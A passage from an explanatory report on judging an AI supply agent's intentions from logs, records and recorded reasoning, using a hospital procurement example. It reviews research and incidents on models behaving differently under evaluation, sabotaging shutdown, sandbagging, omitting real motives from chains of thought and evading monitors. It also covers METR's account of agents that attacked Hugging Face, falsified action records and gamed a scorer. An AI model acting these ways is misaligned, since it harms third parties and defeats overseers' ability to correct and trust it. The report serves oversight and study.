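5. Otherwise, the supply agent formally proposes the change, waits for authorisation, makes the change and reports it.
6. The report includes hashes of the order line before and after the change. If the group has altered the quantity in the meantime, the first hash is out of date and the coordinator rejects the report.

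The coordinator's Lamport clock sets the official order of events. A second number increases whenever the coordinator restarts, so that nobody confuses old messages with new ones.

The announcement in step 2 is useful evidence of intention because the agent makes it before anyone knows the outcome. If the supply agent announces that it will wait for code A and then ships code B, the record contains both the plan and the departure from it. But the agent can still announce a false plan, and MPAC doesn't require agents to record all the options they had or the instructions they were given, so the two organisations would have to add those.

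The design depends heavily on the coordinator, which Qian and colleagues assume to be well behaved. If the distributor runs it, the distributor is again the main writer of the record. The coordinator is also a single point of failure, and they list checking signatures across organisations as unfinished work. The group would therefore want two-sided receipts as well. The coordinator can reject a change to the order, but this will stop a lorry only if the warehouse is set up to follow the coordinator's decisions.

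The main MPAC experiment measured speed. Three agents reviewing code finished in 27 seconds with MPAC and in 132 seconds when they worked one after another with human mediation. That was a single run, and it didn't test whether an outsider could use the record to settle a dispute.

### Logging rules and guidance

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to allow automatic recording of events throughout their lifetime. Under a July 2026 amendment, this duty applies from 2 December 2027 to uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. An agent that orders or supplies tubing probably falls into neither category, so the hospital group should not rely on the Act for logs. Zhao and colleagues note that even where Article 12 applies, it doesn't specify which records would settle a particular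 claim.

Technical standards may eventually cover some of this. In September 2026, an international standard on AI logging, ISO/IEC 24970, was at the final-draft stage, and a European one, prEN 18229-1, was awaiting approval. An IETF draft on agent identity calls for tamper-evident audit records. Its minimum fields include the action an agent requested but not details such as the recipient. A log that met this minimum could show that the supply agent changed a product without showing which product it chose.

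Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026. The framework calls for organisations to give each agent an identity, so that they can track its behaviour and establish who is accountable for it. An identity would help the group connect a log entry to a particular supply agent, but it would not ensure that the entry is accurate.

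In May 2026, researchers, developers and officials at the second International Scientific Exchange on AI Safety in Singapore agreed on ten principles for managing agents. One is auditability, which means authorised parties can reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions during and after its work. Under the accompanying guidance, developers should log inputs, tool calls, results and reasoning, including plans the agent rejected. These logs would cover much of what the group needs to know about a substitution.

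Under the same guidance, whoever operates the orchestration layer (the software that directs several agents) is responsible for keeping records coherent across organisations. The joint reorder has no such operator unless the two sides appoint one, for example to run an MPAC coordinator. Their contract should therefore specify who will match the two logs, how quickly each side must produce its records and how long it must keep them.

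## Inferring intentions from recorded actions

Suppose the hospital group now has a record it trusts, covering fifty past orders in which the supply agent never substituted a product without asking. The agent had no reason to substitute in most of those orders, so the record provides less evidence than it seems to about what the agent will do in the next shortage.

### Updating on fifty clean entries

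The group started with a probability of 0.7 that the agent asks first, which is odds of 0.7 to 0.3, or about 2.33 to 1. The group revises these odds using Bayes' rule. For each entry, it divides the probability that an agent that asks first would have produced the entry by the probability that an opportunist would have, then multiplies the odds by that ratio.

In 45 of the orders, the product was in stock and a substitute would have earned the distributor nothing extra. Either type of agent would have shipped what the group ordered, so the ratio is 1 and the odds don't change.

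The other five are diagnostic cases, meaning recorded occasions on which agents of different types would have acted differently. They were small orders in which the product had run short and substitution paid. Suppose that in such cases an agent that asks first does so 98 per cent of the time, since even a good agent sometimes slips. An opportunist asks 60 per cent of the time, because some buyers reply so quickly that asking costs it nothing. Each clean case then multiplies the odds by 0.98/0.60, or about 1.63, and five of them multiply the odds by

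(0.98/0.60)<sup>5</sup> ≈ 11.6.

The odds rise to about 27 to 1, a probability of about 0.96, well above the 0.8 the group needs to coordinate.

| Record | Odds multiplied by | Probability that the agent asks first |
|---|---|---|
| 45 routine orders | 1 | 0.70 |
| One clean diagnostic case | 1.63 | 0.79 |
| Two clean diagnostic cases | 2.67 | 0.86 |
| Five clean diagnostic cases | 11.6 | 0.96 |
| Four clean diagnostic cases and one silent substitution | 0.36 | 0.45 |

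A silent substitution multiplies the odds by 0.02/0.40, or 0.05, and the group would need about six clean cases to offset it. If the group mistakenly counted all fifty orders as diagnostic, it would multiply the odds by about 45 billion and feel certain. It should therefore first identify the diagnostic cases from the stock levels, prices and available options that the two sides agreed to log.

The result also depends on the two percentages, which are invented here and which the group would have to estimate. If an opportunist asks 80 per cent of the time in small cases, five clean cases raise the probability to only 0.87. If it asks 90 per cent of the time, the probability rises to 0.78, which isn't enough.

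Multiplying the ratios also assumes that the five cases are independent. If all five happened on one afternoon, when a manager had told the agent to clear every change with the buyer, the group learns little more from them than it would from a single case.

### When the distributor chooses the cases

Now suppose there were eight diagnostic cases. The group asked for five examples, and the distributor sent five clean ones. Either type of distributor would send its best five, so the group should compare how likely each type was to have at least five clean cases among the eight.

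An agent that asks first would almost certainly have at least five clean cases out of eight. An opportunist that asks 60 per cent of the time would have that many with a probability of about 0.59. Five cases chosen by the distributor therefore raise the odds by a factor of only 1/0.59, or about 1.7, which is about as much as one case that nobody chose would raise them. The probability rises to just under 0.80, so the group should still decline.

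The three missing cases could greatly change the group's estimate. If all three turned out to be silent substitutions, the probability that the agent asks first would fall below 1 per cent. An agent that asks first would have a clean record in all eight cases about 85 per cent of the time, so its distributor would usually be willing to send all of them. If the distributor refuses to send the other three and confidentiality doesn't prevent it, the group should lower its estimate further.

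The group can avoid the problem by choosing the cases itself. It knows its own order numbers, so it can pick five of the eight at random and ask for those. If all five are clean, the full factor of 11.6 applies.

### When the agent behaves well on the record

An opportunist may behave well whenever someone is recording it. If it then asks 98 per cent of the time, as an agent that asks first does, each clean case has a likelihood ratio of 1, and the probability stays at 0.7 however many clean cases are recorded.

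More realistically, only some opportunists would do this. Let *f* be the share of opportunists that behave well on the record. However many clean cases the group collects, its probability cannot rise above

0.7 / (0.7 + 0.3*f*).

If half of opportunists behave this way, the ceiling is about 0.82. If more than about 58 per cent do, the group cannot reach 0.8, however many clean cases there are. The formula is the same as for the distributor's declaration, with *f* in place of *q*.

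An opportunist that keeps its record clean gives up the profit from each substitution it would otherwise have made, but that loss may be too small to matter. If a silent substitution on a small order earns $300, asking in all five cases costs the opportunist at most $1,500, and a silent substitution on one large order might earn several times that. Clean cases from larger orders are better evidence because an opportunist would have to give up more profit to produce them.

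### Why actions leave aims open

So far the group has asked which of two types fits the record. It might hope to do better by working backwards from the agent's actions to its aims. Researchers call this inverse reinforcement learning. They represent aims as a reward function, which gives a number to each action in each situation, and look for the function the agent appears to be maximising.

*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) describes the full set of reward functions that would make a given behaviour optimal. The set is usually large. It includes every reward function under which, in every situation, the agent's action leads to at least as much total reward as any alternative. A supply agent that always asks could be rewarded for usable tubing on the wards, for avoiding fines, or for receiving messages from buyers. The set also includes a function that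 gives zero reward to everything, because every action is then equally good.

More varied observations can help. An agent that cares only about fines will stop asking when there is no fine, so watching it under a contract without fines would rule out one explanation. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) proved a version of this for agents that are more likely to choose better actions but don't always do so. If such an agent has the same reward function in sufficiently different environments, an observer can recover that function, apart from a constant that doesn't affect behaviour. But the observer has to know how the agent turns rewards into choices, which the hospital group doesn't know.

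In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) divide an agent into a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward function into actions and includes all the agent's mistakes and biases. The observer sees only the actions. Any behaviour is compatible with any reward function, because one possible planner ignores the reward function and always produces the observed behaviour.

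Three explanations of the agent that always asks show the difficulty:

- It wants the wards to have usable tubing and is good at getting what it wants.
- It wants the wards to have unusable tubing and always picks the worst action for that purpose.
- It wants nothing and follows a fixed list of responses.

Most people would choose the first explanation, perhaps because it seems simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that simplicity doesn't justify the choice. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function. Turning the first explanation into the second takes only two minus signs, one on the reward function and one on the planner, so the two programs are about equally long. Some explanations like the third have even shorter programs, since they need little more than a description of the behaviour. Program length depends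 on the programming language, and the result holds only for languages that Armstrong and Mindermann consider reasonable.

They conclude that an observer must add assumptions that cannot be learned from any amount of behaviour, such as that the agent is fairly competent. Competence is easy to assume for a commercial agent that books deliveries correctly all day, but harder to assume when judging a single bad delivery. If the supply agent sends the wrong infusion set, it may have wanted the sale, or it may have trusted a catalogue that lists the two sets as one item. The action is the same in both cases, so the group has to decide how much incompetence to assume.

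### Santos-Grueiro's result on evaluation

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, considers an agent that may act differently when someone is evaluating it. The argument uses four definitions:

- An **evaluation regime** is a finite procedure for observing an agent, such as a set of test questions. It covers only some of the situations the agent could meet.
- An **alignment hypothesis** is a complete account of how the agent would behave in every situation, including those outside the evaluation.
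- An agent is **evaluation-aware** if its behaviour depends on a signal that is correlated with the evaluation, such as the format of a question. It doesn't have to understand that it is being tested.
- Two hypotheses are **normatively indistinguishable** if they assign the same probability to everything the evaluator could observe.

The theorem assumes that the evaluator sees only a finite set of situations, that some of the possible agents can respond to the signal, and that at least two hypotheses agree on everything inside the evaluation but differ outside it. Under these assumptions, no test within the evaluation can distinguish the two hypotheses. The proof calculates the probability of a test record by multiplying the probabilities of the evaluator's moves and the agent's moves. These probabilities are the same under both hypotheses, so every possible record is equally likely under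 each.

The result depends almost entirely on the third assumption. If two hypotheses agree wherever the evaluator looks, the evaluator's observations cannot separate them, even if the agent has no signal to respond to. Evaluation awareness matters because it makes such a pair more plausible. The theorem doesn't establish how common these agents are, so the hospital group still has to estimate *f*. Santos-Grueiro presents the result as conditional and does not claim that testing is useless or that good behaviour implies deception.

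Agents with similar records can behave very differently when conditions change. In one simulation, one agent always avoided lava on its way across a grid, while another took shortcuts when it saw few guardrails. In 100,000 test runs with guardrails always present, the first failed 0.009 per cent of the time and the second 0.008 per cent. When guardrails were present only half the time, the first failed 0.024 per cent of the time and the second 48 per cent.

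As a real example, Santos-Grueiro also trained a small language model, with 3 billion parameters, to give one harmless label when its instructions announced an evaluation and another when they announced normal use. On new questions, the model always gave the intended label when the announcement used the original wording, but it did so in only 16 per cent of 2,880 cases when the announcement was paraphrased. Two-thirds of the answers in those cases contained neither label, and all but one of the remaining 960 used the evaluation label.

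This shows that a language model can behave differently under evaluation than outside it. It is weaker evidence that models develop this behaviour on their own, because this one was trained to do it. The model also seems to have learned to recognise particular phrases rather than evaluations in general. A more capable model might recognise evaluations more reliably.

Santos-Grueiro's suggested remedy is to examine a model's internal states, which might differ even when its behaviour doesn't. The hospital group cannot access these states, and current tools for reading them offer no guarantees. An outside assessor might be able to try this.

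### Are operating records harder to perform for?

One reply is that the group's record comes from ordinary business. An agent can often recognise a test by its artificial format, but an order for forty infusion sets looks like any other order.

A formula in Santos-Grueiro's paper supports this reply. It limits how much an agent's behaviour can differ between two settings, based on how well the agent can tell which setting it is in. Suppose orders are equally likely to be watched or unwatched, and the supply agent can guess which with 55 per cent accuracy. Its probability of asking can then differ by at most about 10 percentage points between the two. An opportunist that asks 60 per cent of the time when unwatched could ask at most 70 per cent when watched. Five clean cases would still raise the group's probability to about 0.93.

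There is also some evidence that a model can suspect a test without changing its behaviour. Aditya and Gerson (2026), in *Why did my model do that?*, asked an open-weight model, Kimi K2.5, to improve a company's funding email. The company's files included a legal review showing that its main client used its product for mass surveillance. The model warned the investors in about 65 per cent of runs. It behaved nearly the same whether or not it had written that the situation might be a test. The comparison can't identify runs in which the model noticed the test but didn't write about it.

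The reply works less well for the hospital group than it first appears, because if every order produces a receipt and a scan at the loading bay, the supply agent doesn't need to guess which orders are watched. This helps in one way, because an opportunist that behaves well whenever it is recorded will behave well on every recorded order. The danger is in what the records don't capture, such as a connector that was changed but kept its old code, and in orders so profitable that the agent accepts being caught. The group can't hide an order's size from the agent, so a history of small orders doesn't show what the agent will do with a large one.

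### Predicting conduct without knowing values

A second reply is that the group only needs to predict what the agent will do in a shortage. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument allows for this. They assume that the observer knows what the agent will do in every situation, and show that its aims remain unclear even then. If two supply agents would both ask in every shortage, the group can deal with either, whatever its aims.

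*Stated values, revealed habits*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, takes a similar view of AI testing. It recommends thinking of what a model tends to do as a habit, because words such as "preferences" and "values" can mislead. The group could treat asking as a habit and estimate how strong it is. Laplace's rule of succession, a simple method for this, initially treats every rate of asking as equally likely. If the agent asked in all five cases, the rule gives a probability of 6/7, or about 86 per cent, that it will ask in the next similar case.

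The earlier calculation gives about 97 per cent for the same event. Part of the difference comes from the group's starting estimate of 0.7, and part from its assumption that there are only two types of agent. Laplace's rule allows for an agent that asks, say, 85 per cent of the time, which the two-type calculation excludes.

Both estimates apply only to cases like the past ones. Habits are probably enough for a routine shortage, but they are a poor guide to the first changed connector because the record contains nothing similar.

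### Modelling a counterpart by type

The calculation with two types is a small example of an established method. An agent using it starts with a list of types, each of which is a rule giving the probability of every action after any history. After each action, the agent updates the types' probabilities, then predicts the next action by averaging the types' predictions, weighted by those probabilities. *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (2017) surveys this and related methods.

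More recent work uses language models to estimate some of the probabilities. In *AutoToM* (2025), a language model judges whether a statement is likely, given the speaker's beliefs and goal. The model is instructed to assume that a speaker who wants to help will say what they believe, and that one who wants to hinder will say something different. This assumption is a reasonable start, but it would misjudge an opportunist that tells the truth until a lie becomes profitable. The hospital group would need to check such estimates against real cases before using them in place of the 98 and 60 per cent figures.

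*Are You Doing What I Think You Are Doing?* (Albrecht and Ramamoorthy, 2019) points out that the method's probabilities only compare the types on the list with one another. If the true type isn't on the list, the method can become almost certain of a wrong one, and more data won't fix this.

Suppose the record contains thirty diagnostic cases, and the supply agent asked in all twenty that fell on weekdays but in none of the ten that fell at weekends. An agent that asks first would almost never make ten substitutions without asking, so the group becomes practically certain that the agent is an opportunist. But an opportunist that asks 60 per cent of the time would hardly ever produce this pattern either. The agent may have no one to ask at weekends, in which case a weekend phone number might solve the problem. The group could miss this explanation if it stopped at the calculation.

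Albrecht and Ramamoorthy developed a test that considers one type at a time and asks whether it could have produced the observed actions. In simplified form, it works as follows:

1. At each past step, use the hypothesised type to generate an action it might have taken.
2. Score how well the real actions fit the type, and do the same for the generated ones.
3. Repeat the generation many times to learn how much the scores vary by chance.
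4. Reject the type if the real score would be very unusual, for example if the test's result falls below a 1 per cent cut-off.

Whether the test rejects a wrong hypothesis can depend on the score it uses. In the weekend example, the agent asked in 20 of 30 cases, or 67 per cent. That total is consistent with an opportunist that asks 60 per cent of the time, but a test that scored weekdays and weekends separately would reject this hypothesis. Similarly, in Albrecht and Ramamoorthy's simulations with randomly generated behaviour, the test was very poor at rejecting wrong hypotheses when the score was based on overall frequencies, but often close to 100 per cent accurate with other scores.

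The test did less well on agents that adapt to the other player. In 78 simple two-player games, it generally kept correct hypotheses but rejected wrong ones with mixed success. Sometimes it failed because the observer had never created a situation in which the true and hypothesised types would act differently. Accuracy improved considerably when the observer acted at random, because it saw more of the other agent's behaviour. Accuracy remained fairly low for agents controlled by neural networks, some of which differed only slightly from one another.

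Each simulation lasted 10,000 steps, but the hospital group has only five useful cases. An opportunist would produce five clean cases by luck about 8 per cent of the time, so a test with a 1 per cent cut-off couldn't even rule out an opportunist. The group could get more cases from other customers' histories, though these may involve a different version of the agent. When it has plenty of tubing in reserve, it can also create its own cases by placing small genuine orders, some of them at weekends, for products that are nearly out of stock. The distributor can't choose these cases, and a silent substitution would do little harm.

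### Changing the situation: the shutdown experiments

Varying the situation can also separate two explanations of the same behaviour. In the best-known recent example, Palisade Research gave AI models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. Some models sabotaged the shutdown mechanism. They might have been protecting themselves or trying to finish the maths, and the original situation couldn't show which.

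*Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (Rajamanoharan and Nanda, Google DeepMind, 2025) reports a similar experiment that varied the situation in several ways. Gemini 2.5 Pro counted as complying only if it asked for the next problem immediately after the shutdown notice.

| Situation | Gemini 2.5 Pro complied |
|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| The user says in advance to allow a shutdown | 84% |
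| The user says that allowing a shutdown takes priority over every other instruction | 100% |
| As above, and the model learns that a newer model will replace it | 100% |
| The shutdown request comes after the maths is finished | 100% |

Each figure comes from 1,000 runs. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time in the last three situations, in 500 runs each.

A model with a strong drive to survive should have resisted in those three situations, above all when it learned that it would be replaced. A model trying to finish its task would have had no reason to resist once the user had settled the priority or the task was over. Google DeepMind therefore attributes the resistance in this experiment to ambiguous instructions. The researchers don't rule out a mild preference for survival, and they note that the model often suspected the situation was a puzzle.

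In Palisade's follow-up experiments, however, its own clearer instructions reduced resistance, but some models still resisted. When the Google DeepMind team tried Palisade's instructions in its version of the experiment, they worked less well than the team's own, so small differences in wording evidently matter a great deal. Both teams now explain much of the resistance as an attempt to complete the task.

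A commenter on the article objected to the word "ambiguity", arguing that the model had worked out that it could not finish its task if it was switched off, and that the clearer instruction merely outweighed this reasoning. The commenter argued that the same reasoning would apply to many other tasks, and that nobody can write an instruction for every harmful shortcut it might lead to. One reply was that the experiment shows only that a model may resist shutdown because it would block the task it has just received, and gives no evidence that models seek to preserve themselves in general. Because the experiment varied the instructions for only one task, it can't show how far the reasoning would extend to others.

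Rajamanoharan and Nanda later advised Gerson and Aditya, who found a similar pattern when they gave the model DeepSeek R1 an arithmetic test (*How to design environments for understanding model motives*, 2026). A file stated that developers would not release models that scored above 50 per cent and would make them unlearn what they knew. R1 scored at or below 50 per cent in about 60 per cent of runs, although it could have scored almost 100 per cent. It seems to have concluded that the user wanted a low score, although its behaviour looked like self-protection. Two sets of changes that clarified the user's intention cut the rate to 6.5 and 4.2 per cent, and the combined changes cut o3's rate from about 32 per cent to zero. In the discussion of *Why did my model do that?*, a reader disputed that confusion fully explained o3's behaviour, and the researchers said they were less confident about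 o3 because they couldn't see its full reasoning.

Some behaviour has several causes at once. In the funding-email experiment, Aditya and Gerson removed the ethically troubling material from the legal review, and the share of runs with a warning fell from 65 to 35 per cent. It approached zero only when they also removed several other possible reasons. The recipient mattered too. The model disclosed the problem in 88 per cent of emails to the company's board, 29 per cent of those to a reporter and 11 per cent of those to landlords. Concern about surveillance alone would not explain such large differences. Aditya and Gerson also warn that changing the situation may alter more than the researcher intended, so a drop in the behaviour doesn't always identify its cause.

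### A test for the supply agent

Suppose the supply agent has sent another maker's set without asking, on a day when its manager wanted every late order cleared. It may have been after the sale, or it may have thought that clearing late orders mattered more than asking. The hospital group can't rerun the case itself, but it can ask the distributor or an assessor to do so in a test environment with three changes, one at a time:

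- **Settle the priority.** The instructions state that asking the buyer comes before shipping on time. An agent that was confused about priorities should now ask.
- **Remove the profit.** The substitute earns the distributor no more than waiting would. An agent that was after the sale should now ask more often, while one that was clearing late orders should behave as before.
- **Remove the deadline.** The order is no longer late, but the substitute still earns more. An agent that was clearing late orders should now ask, while one that was after the sale may still ship.

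Gerson and Aditya's advice on designing such situations applies here. The instructions should have only one reasonable reading, nothing in the files should suggest the bad action, and the case should look like real business. A stock file containing the line "customers never notice substitutes" would spoil the test, because the agent might take it as permission. The assessor should also run each version many times, since the same agent may ask in one run and ship without asking in the next.

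If the first change stops the silent substitutions, the distributor can easily prevent them by putting the priority into the agent's live instructions. The group still wouldn't know whether the agent cares about the wards, because an opportunistic agent that obeys clear rules would also stop making substitutions silently.

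## Reading an agent's recorded reasoning

Rerunning a case takes time, and the distributor may already have a quicker clue to why its agent sent another maker's set. Many agents run on reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. If the distributor kept this text, someone can read what the supply agent wrote between finding the shelf empty and releasing the lorry.

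### What the text adds to a record of actions

In each of these four invented cases, the agent shipped the same substitute without asking.

| What the agent wrote before shipping | What it suggests | What the group would want |
|---|---|---|
| "The catalogue lists B as the same item as A." | A mistake | A corrected catalogue |
| "The rule is to ask, but the manager wants late orders cleared today." | The agent weighed the rule and ranked it second | A clear priority in the instructions |
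| "I should ask the equipment desk, but I have no weekend number." | The agent considered a human and found no way to reach one | A weekend contact |
| "If I ask, the buyer may cancel. Ship it and note it on the slip." | Design | A penalty, or another supplier |

The delivery record is the same in all four. Without the recorded reasoning, the group could tell them apart only by having someone rerun the case under different conditions. An assessor who has read the reasoning at least knows which condition to change first.

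The fourth entry is the strongest evidence, because an agent has little reason to make up something damaging about itself. The first is weaker, since an agent that wanted the sale might write the same thing. How much weaker depends on how often agents leave out their real motives.

### How often models leave out the real reason

Written reasoning is faithful to the extent that its steps match the process that produced the answer. That process is hard to observe, so researchers look for signs of a mismatch. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes experiments on Claude models in which researchers cut the reasoning short, inserted mistakes or paraphrased it. If none of these changes affects the answer, the written reasoning probably had little influence on it.

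In another test, reported in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic researchers asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had evidently influenced it, so a faithful account of its reasoning would have mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25 per cent of these cases on average, and DeepSeek R1 in 39 per cent. The researchers also trained models in settings that rewarded wrong answers when a hint pointed to them. The models learned to exploit the hints more than 99 per cent of the time, but in most of the settings they mentioned the hints less than 2 per cent of the time.

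Suppose a supply agent makes silent substitutions for the margin and admits this motive in its recorded reasoning a quarter of the time. Its reasoning would not mention the margin the other three-quarters of the time, so the group could infer very little from the absence of such a remark.

These were 2025 models, and a planted hint is an unusual kind of influence. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for the same problem on standard questions without planted hints. One sign is that a model gives the same answer to two contradictory questions, with a different argument each time. Reasoning models did better than other models but were not entirely faithful.

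### When a model has to write its reasoning down

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) argues that an agent's recorded reasoning is still worth reading. The paper, by researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other organisations, focuses less on whether the text is a complete account than on whether a reader can spot misbehaviour in it, which it calls monitorability.

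Their main argument concerns the Transformer, the design behind nearly all leading language models. A Transformer is a stack of layers, and within one pass, results move only from earlier layers to later ones. For an earlier layer to use a later layer's result, the model has to write something down and read it back. A long enough chain of dependent steps must therefore go through the text, which people can usually understand because models learn from human writing.

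This protects the reader only when a task is hard. On easier tasks a model may still write out its reasoning, but only from habit, which training could remove. Shipping a listed equivalent without asking is an easy decision, so the supply agent could make it without writing down why. A plan to hide many substitutions from the group's auditors over several months would probably take more reasoning, so it would be more likely to leave a trace.

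Korbak and colleagues warn that a harmless-looking chain of thought isn't strong evidence of safety when the task didn't require written reasoning. They also note that models caught misbehaving have often stated their intention openly.

An agent's recorded reasoning can be faithful without being monitorable. For example, a supply agent could write accurately about stock levels and delivery times but omit the one factor the group cares about. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) therefore scores legibility, meaning whether a reader can follow the text, separately from coverage, meaning whether the text contains the reasoning needed to reach the answer. Using a language model to do the scoring takes few resources, but the scores don't replace tests in which a model tries to avoid detection.

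### The position in 2026

At the end of 2025, the outlook for learning about agents' intentions from their recorded reasoning was fairly good. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reported that monitoring a model's reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring its actions and outputs alone.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information. When OpenAI pushed it to evade monitoring, it could underperform on purpose without detection, and it sometimes escaped OpenAI's internal monitors on sabotage tasks. According to Forkast, Astra scored 60.9 per cent for controlling its own reasoning, compared with 16.1 per cent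 for Sol.

OpenAI adds that the evidence of evasion comes largely from tests in which it told the model to evade. It also found no sign of reasoning hidden inside unrelated text, which suggests that the risk may be mostly confined to tasks that need little reasoning. That offers little reassurance to the hospital group, because its main worry is such a task. The system card also reports a decline in monitorability on OpenAI's standard evaluations. *Astra Is Hard To Monitor* quotes that passage, and The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the card's phrase "substantial decrease".

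Astra may still behave better than Sol. OpenAI found it less likely to break safety restrictions, and in a simulation using more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, it drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. But if the monitors relied partly on the reasoning, less revealing reasoning from Astra could explain some of that difference. In the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI advises considering the limits of monitoring when interpreting the alignment results.

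A model's architecture may make its recorded reasoning even harder to rely on. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes Astra as a looped Transformer, which runs information through the same layers repeatedly. This lets the model do more reasoning between written words, which weakens the argument that hard thinking must appear in the text. Forkast links the design to Astra's less legible reasoning. The experts Fortune spoke to were less sure of that link and worried more that other companies would copy the design and take it further.

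OpenAI has published much of its monitorability test suite and added scores for several older models, so that other developers can report scores for their own models. If the distributor names the model its agent uses, the group can check whether that model's developer has published a score. If the score is low or missing, the group can give clean reasoning less weight.

### METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face attack

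In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. The benchmark's authors estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the targets cannot be exploited in the intended way. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

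METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) tried to establish why. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, sent two of its staff and a contractor from Redwood Research to OpenAI for six days. They had more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' shared board, and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and raw reasoning. They also spoke to nine OpenAI researchers.

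The agents' recorded reasoning suggests that they broke in mainly to find information about an automated scorer. They had already worked out how to produce their flags, but they believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that hadn't used the specified flaw. OpenAI wasn't running that check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they had. A log of the break-in would not have revealed this false belief, and someone who knew only about the break-in might have assumed that the agents wanted to steal answers.

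The investigators had an AI system classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined at the busiest time. It found that 97 wanted access to the scorer or information about it, 89 wanted solutions or records of other attempts, and 21 wanted to help other agents. An agent could have more than one reason. The main motive was the scorer for about 60 per cent of the agents and solutions or records for about 30 per cent. METR warns that these two motives were often hard to tell apart and that it had no time to check the classifications in detail. It concludes only that the attack "seemed primarily motivated" by a wish to understand the scorer.

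The agents' actions support this reading. Before the attack, most of their activity on the board was about ways to fool the scorer, and some agents put their own tasks at risk to learn more about it. Giving something up for a stated aim is better evidence of that aim than only writing about it.

The transcripts also showed which rules the agents had considered. Many wrote that the attack was outside their task, but very few changed course. One refused to take part. Another decided not to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines but continued the attack. A search of every transcript found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none did. Some wrote that reporting wasn't their job or that they had no way to do it, while others posted their concerns on the message board.

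METR's tools limited its confidence. The transcripts were too long to read, so GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the analysis. Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and in one case it failed to make clear that an agent had been deceptive. About 5 per cent of the agents involved also ran on Sol, and METR cannot rule out that Sol misled it. The agents' shorthand was also hard to interpret. The investigators at first thought "PHASEONE" was a stage in a project, but it was an agent's name.

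The first batches of transcripts were also unrepresentative. OpenAI had picked about 285 by searching for signs of the intrusion, and they held only about 30 per cent of the relevant activity. Until OpenAI supplied a much fuller set, the investigators did not know that some agents had falsified records of their own actions. They found such falsification in about 7 per cent of transcripts, always as small tests, but found no evidence that agents had manipulated their reasoning. The reasoning may therefore have been a more reliable record than the log of actions in this case. METR doesn't know why the agents did not manipulate it, but suggests they may have been unconcerned about who read it because OpenAI avoids training on chains of thought.

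METR could not run the main model involved, so it couldn't test whether changing the situation changed the behaviour, as Google DeepMind did in the shutdown experiments. The agreed scope also left out how the behaviour arose in training and whether the agents would have behaved worse in other circumstances. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR thinks a full inquiry should cover both questions and could take weeks or months.

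### When the reader is a counterpart

A trading partner is unlikely to get the access METR had, and even METR's came with conditions. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report and allowed only thirty raw excerpts of reasoning, so the investigators paraphrased others. METR found these terms workable, though it admits it made some drafting decisions partly to avoid discouraging companies from inviting outsiders. A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, the copy posted on the forum LessWrong, called the terms extremely restrictive and wanted access like that of air-accident investigators.

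The distributor has ordinary commercial reasons to refuse to share its agent's recorded reasoning, which may reveal the same secrets as the agent's instructions, as well as the lowest price the distributor would accept. The distributor may not even have the full text, because model companies often give customers only a summary.

Disclosing an agent's reasoning can also make that reasoning less reliable as evidence. Korbak and colleagues considered whether developers should show reasoning to users and made no recommendation, because showing it could create pressure to train the text to "look safe". The hospital group could create the same pressure without anyone intending to deceive. If a damaging sentence costs the distributor $20,000, the distributor will look for an agent that doesn't write such sentences, and that agent may still ship the substitutes.

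The agent may also adapt on its own. OpenAI's system card uses "metagaming" for reasoning about how someone will grade, reward or monitor the model. It reserves "oversight gaming" for cases where the model acts on that reasoning in a way that undermines what the result means. A supply agent that expected the group to read its reasoning could do something similar, and Astra's results suggest that newer models are better able to. The ceiling that applied to agents that behave well on the record would then apply to their recorded reasoning too.

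The group should therefore attach penalties to substitutions and to false statements about them, and never to what the agent wrote while deciding.

### Three ways to disclose reasoning

| | Full disclosure to the group | Disclosure to an auditor | A signed summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the group receives | All the reasoning about its orders | Answers to agreed questions | A short statement for each decision |
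| Risk to confidential data | High | Low, if the auditor keeps it secret | Low |
| Pressure to write for the reader | Strongest | Weaker, if the auditor reports only on conduct | Falls mainly on the summary |
| Cost | Mostly the group's reading time | Fees and access | Little |
| Main weakness | The distributor will probably refuse, or edit the text | The auditor may depend on the distributor for its selection | The distributor's side writes it |

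Full disclosure gives the distributor and its agent the most reason to tidy the recorded reasoning, though it looks like the most thorough option. It is hardly worth requesting for infusion sets.

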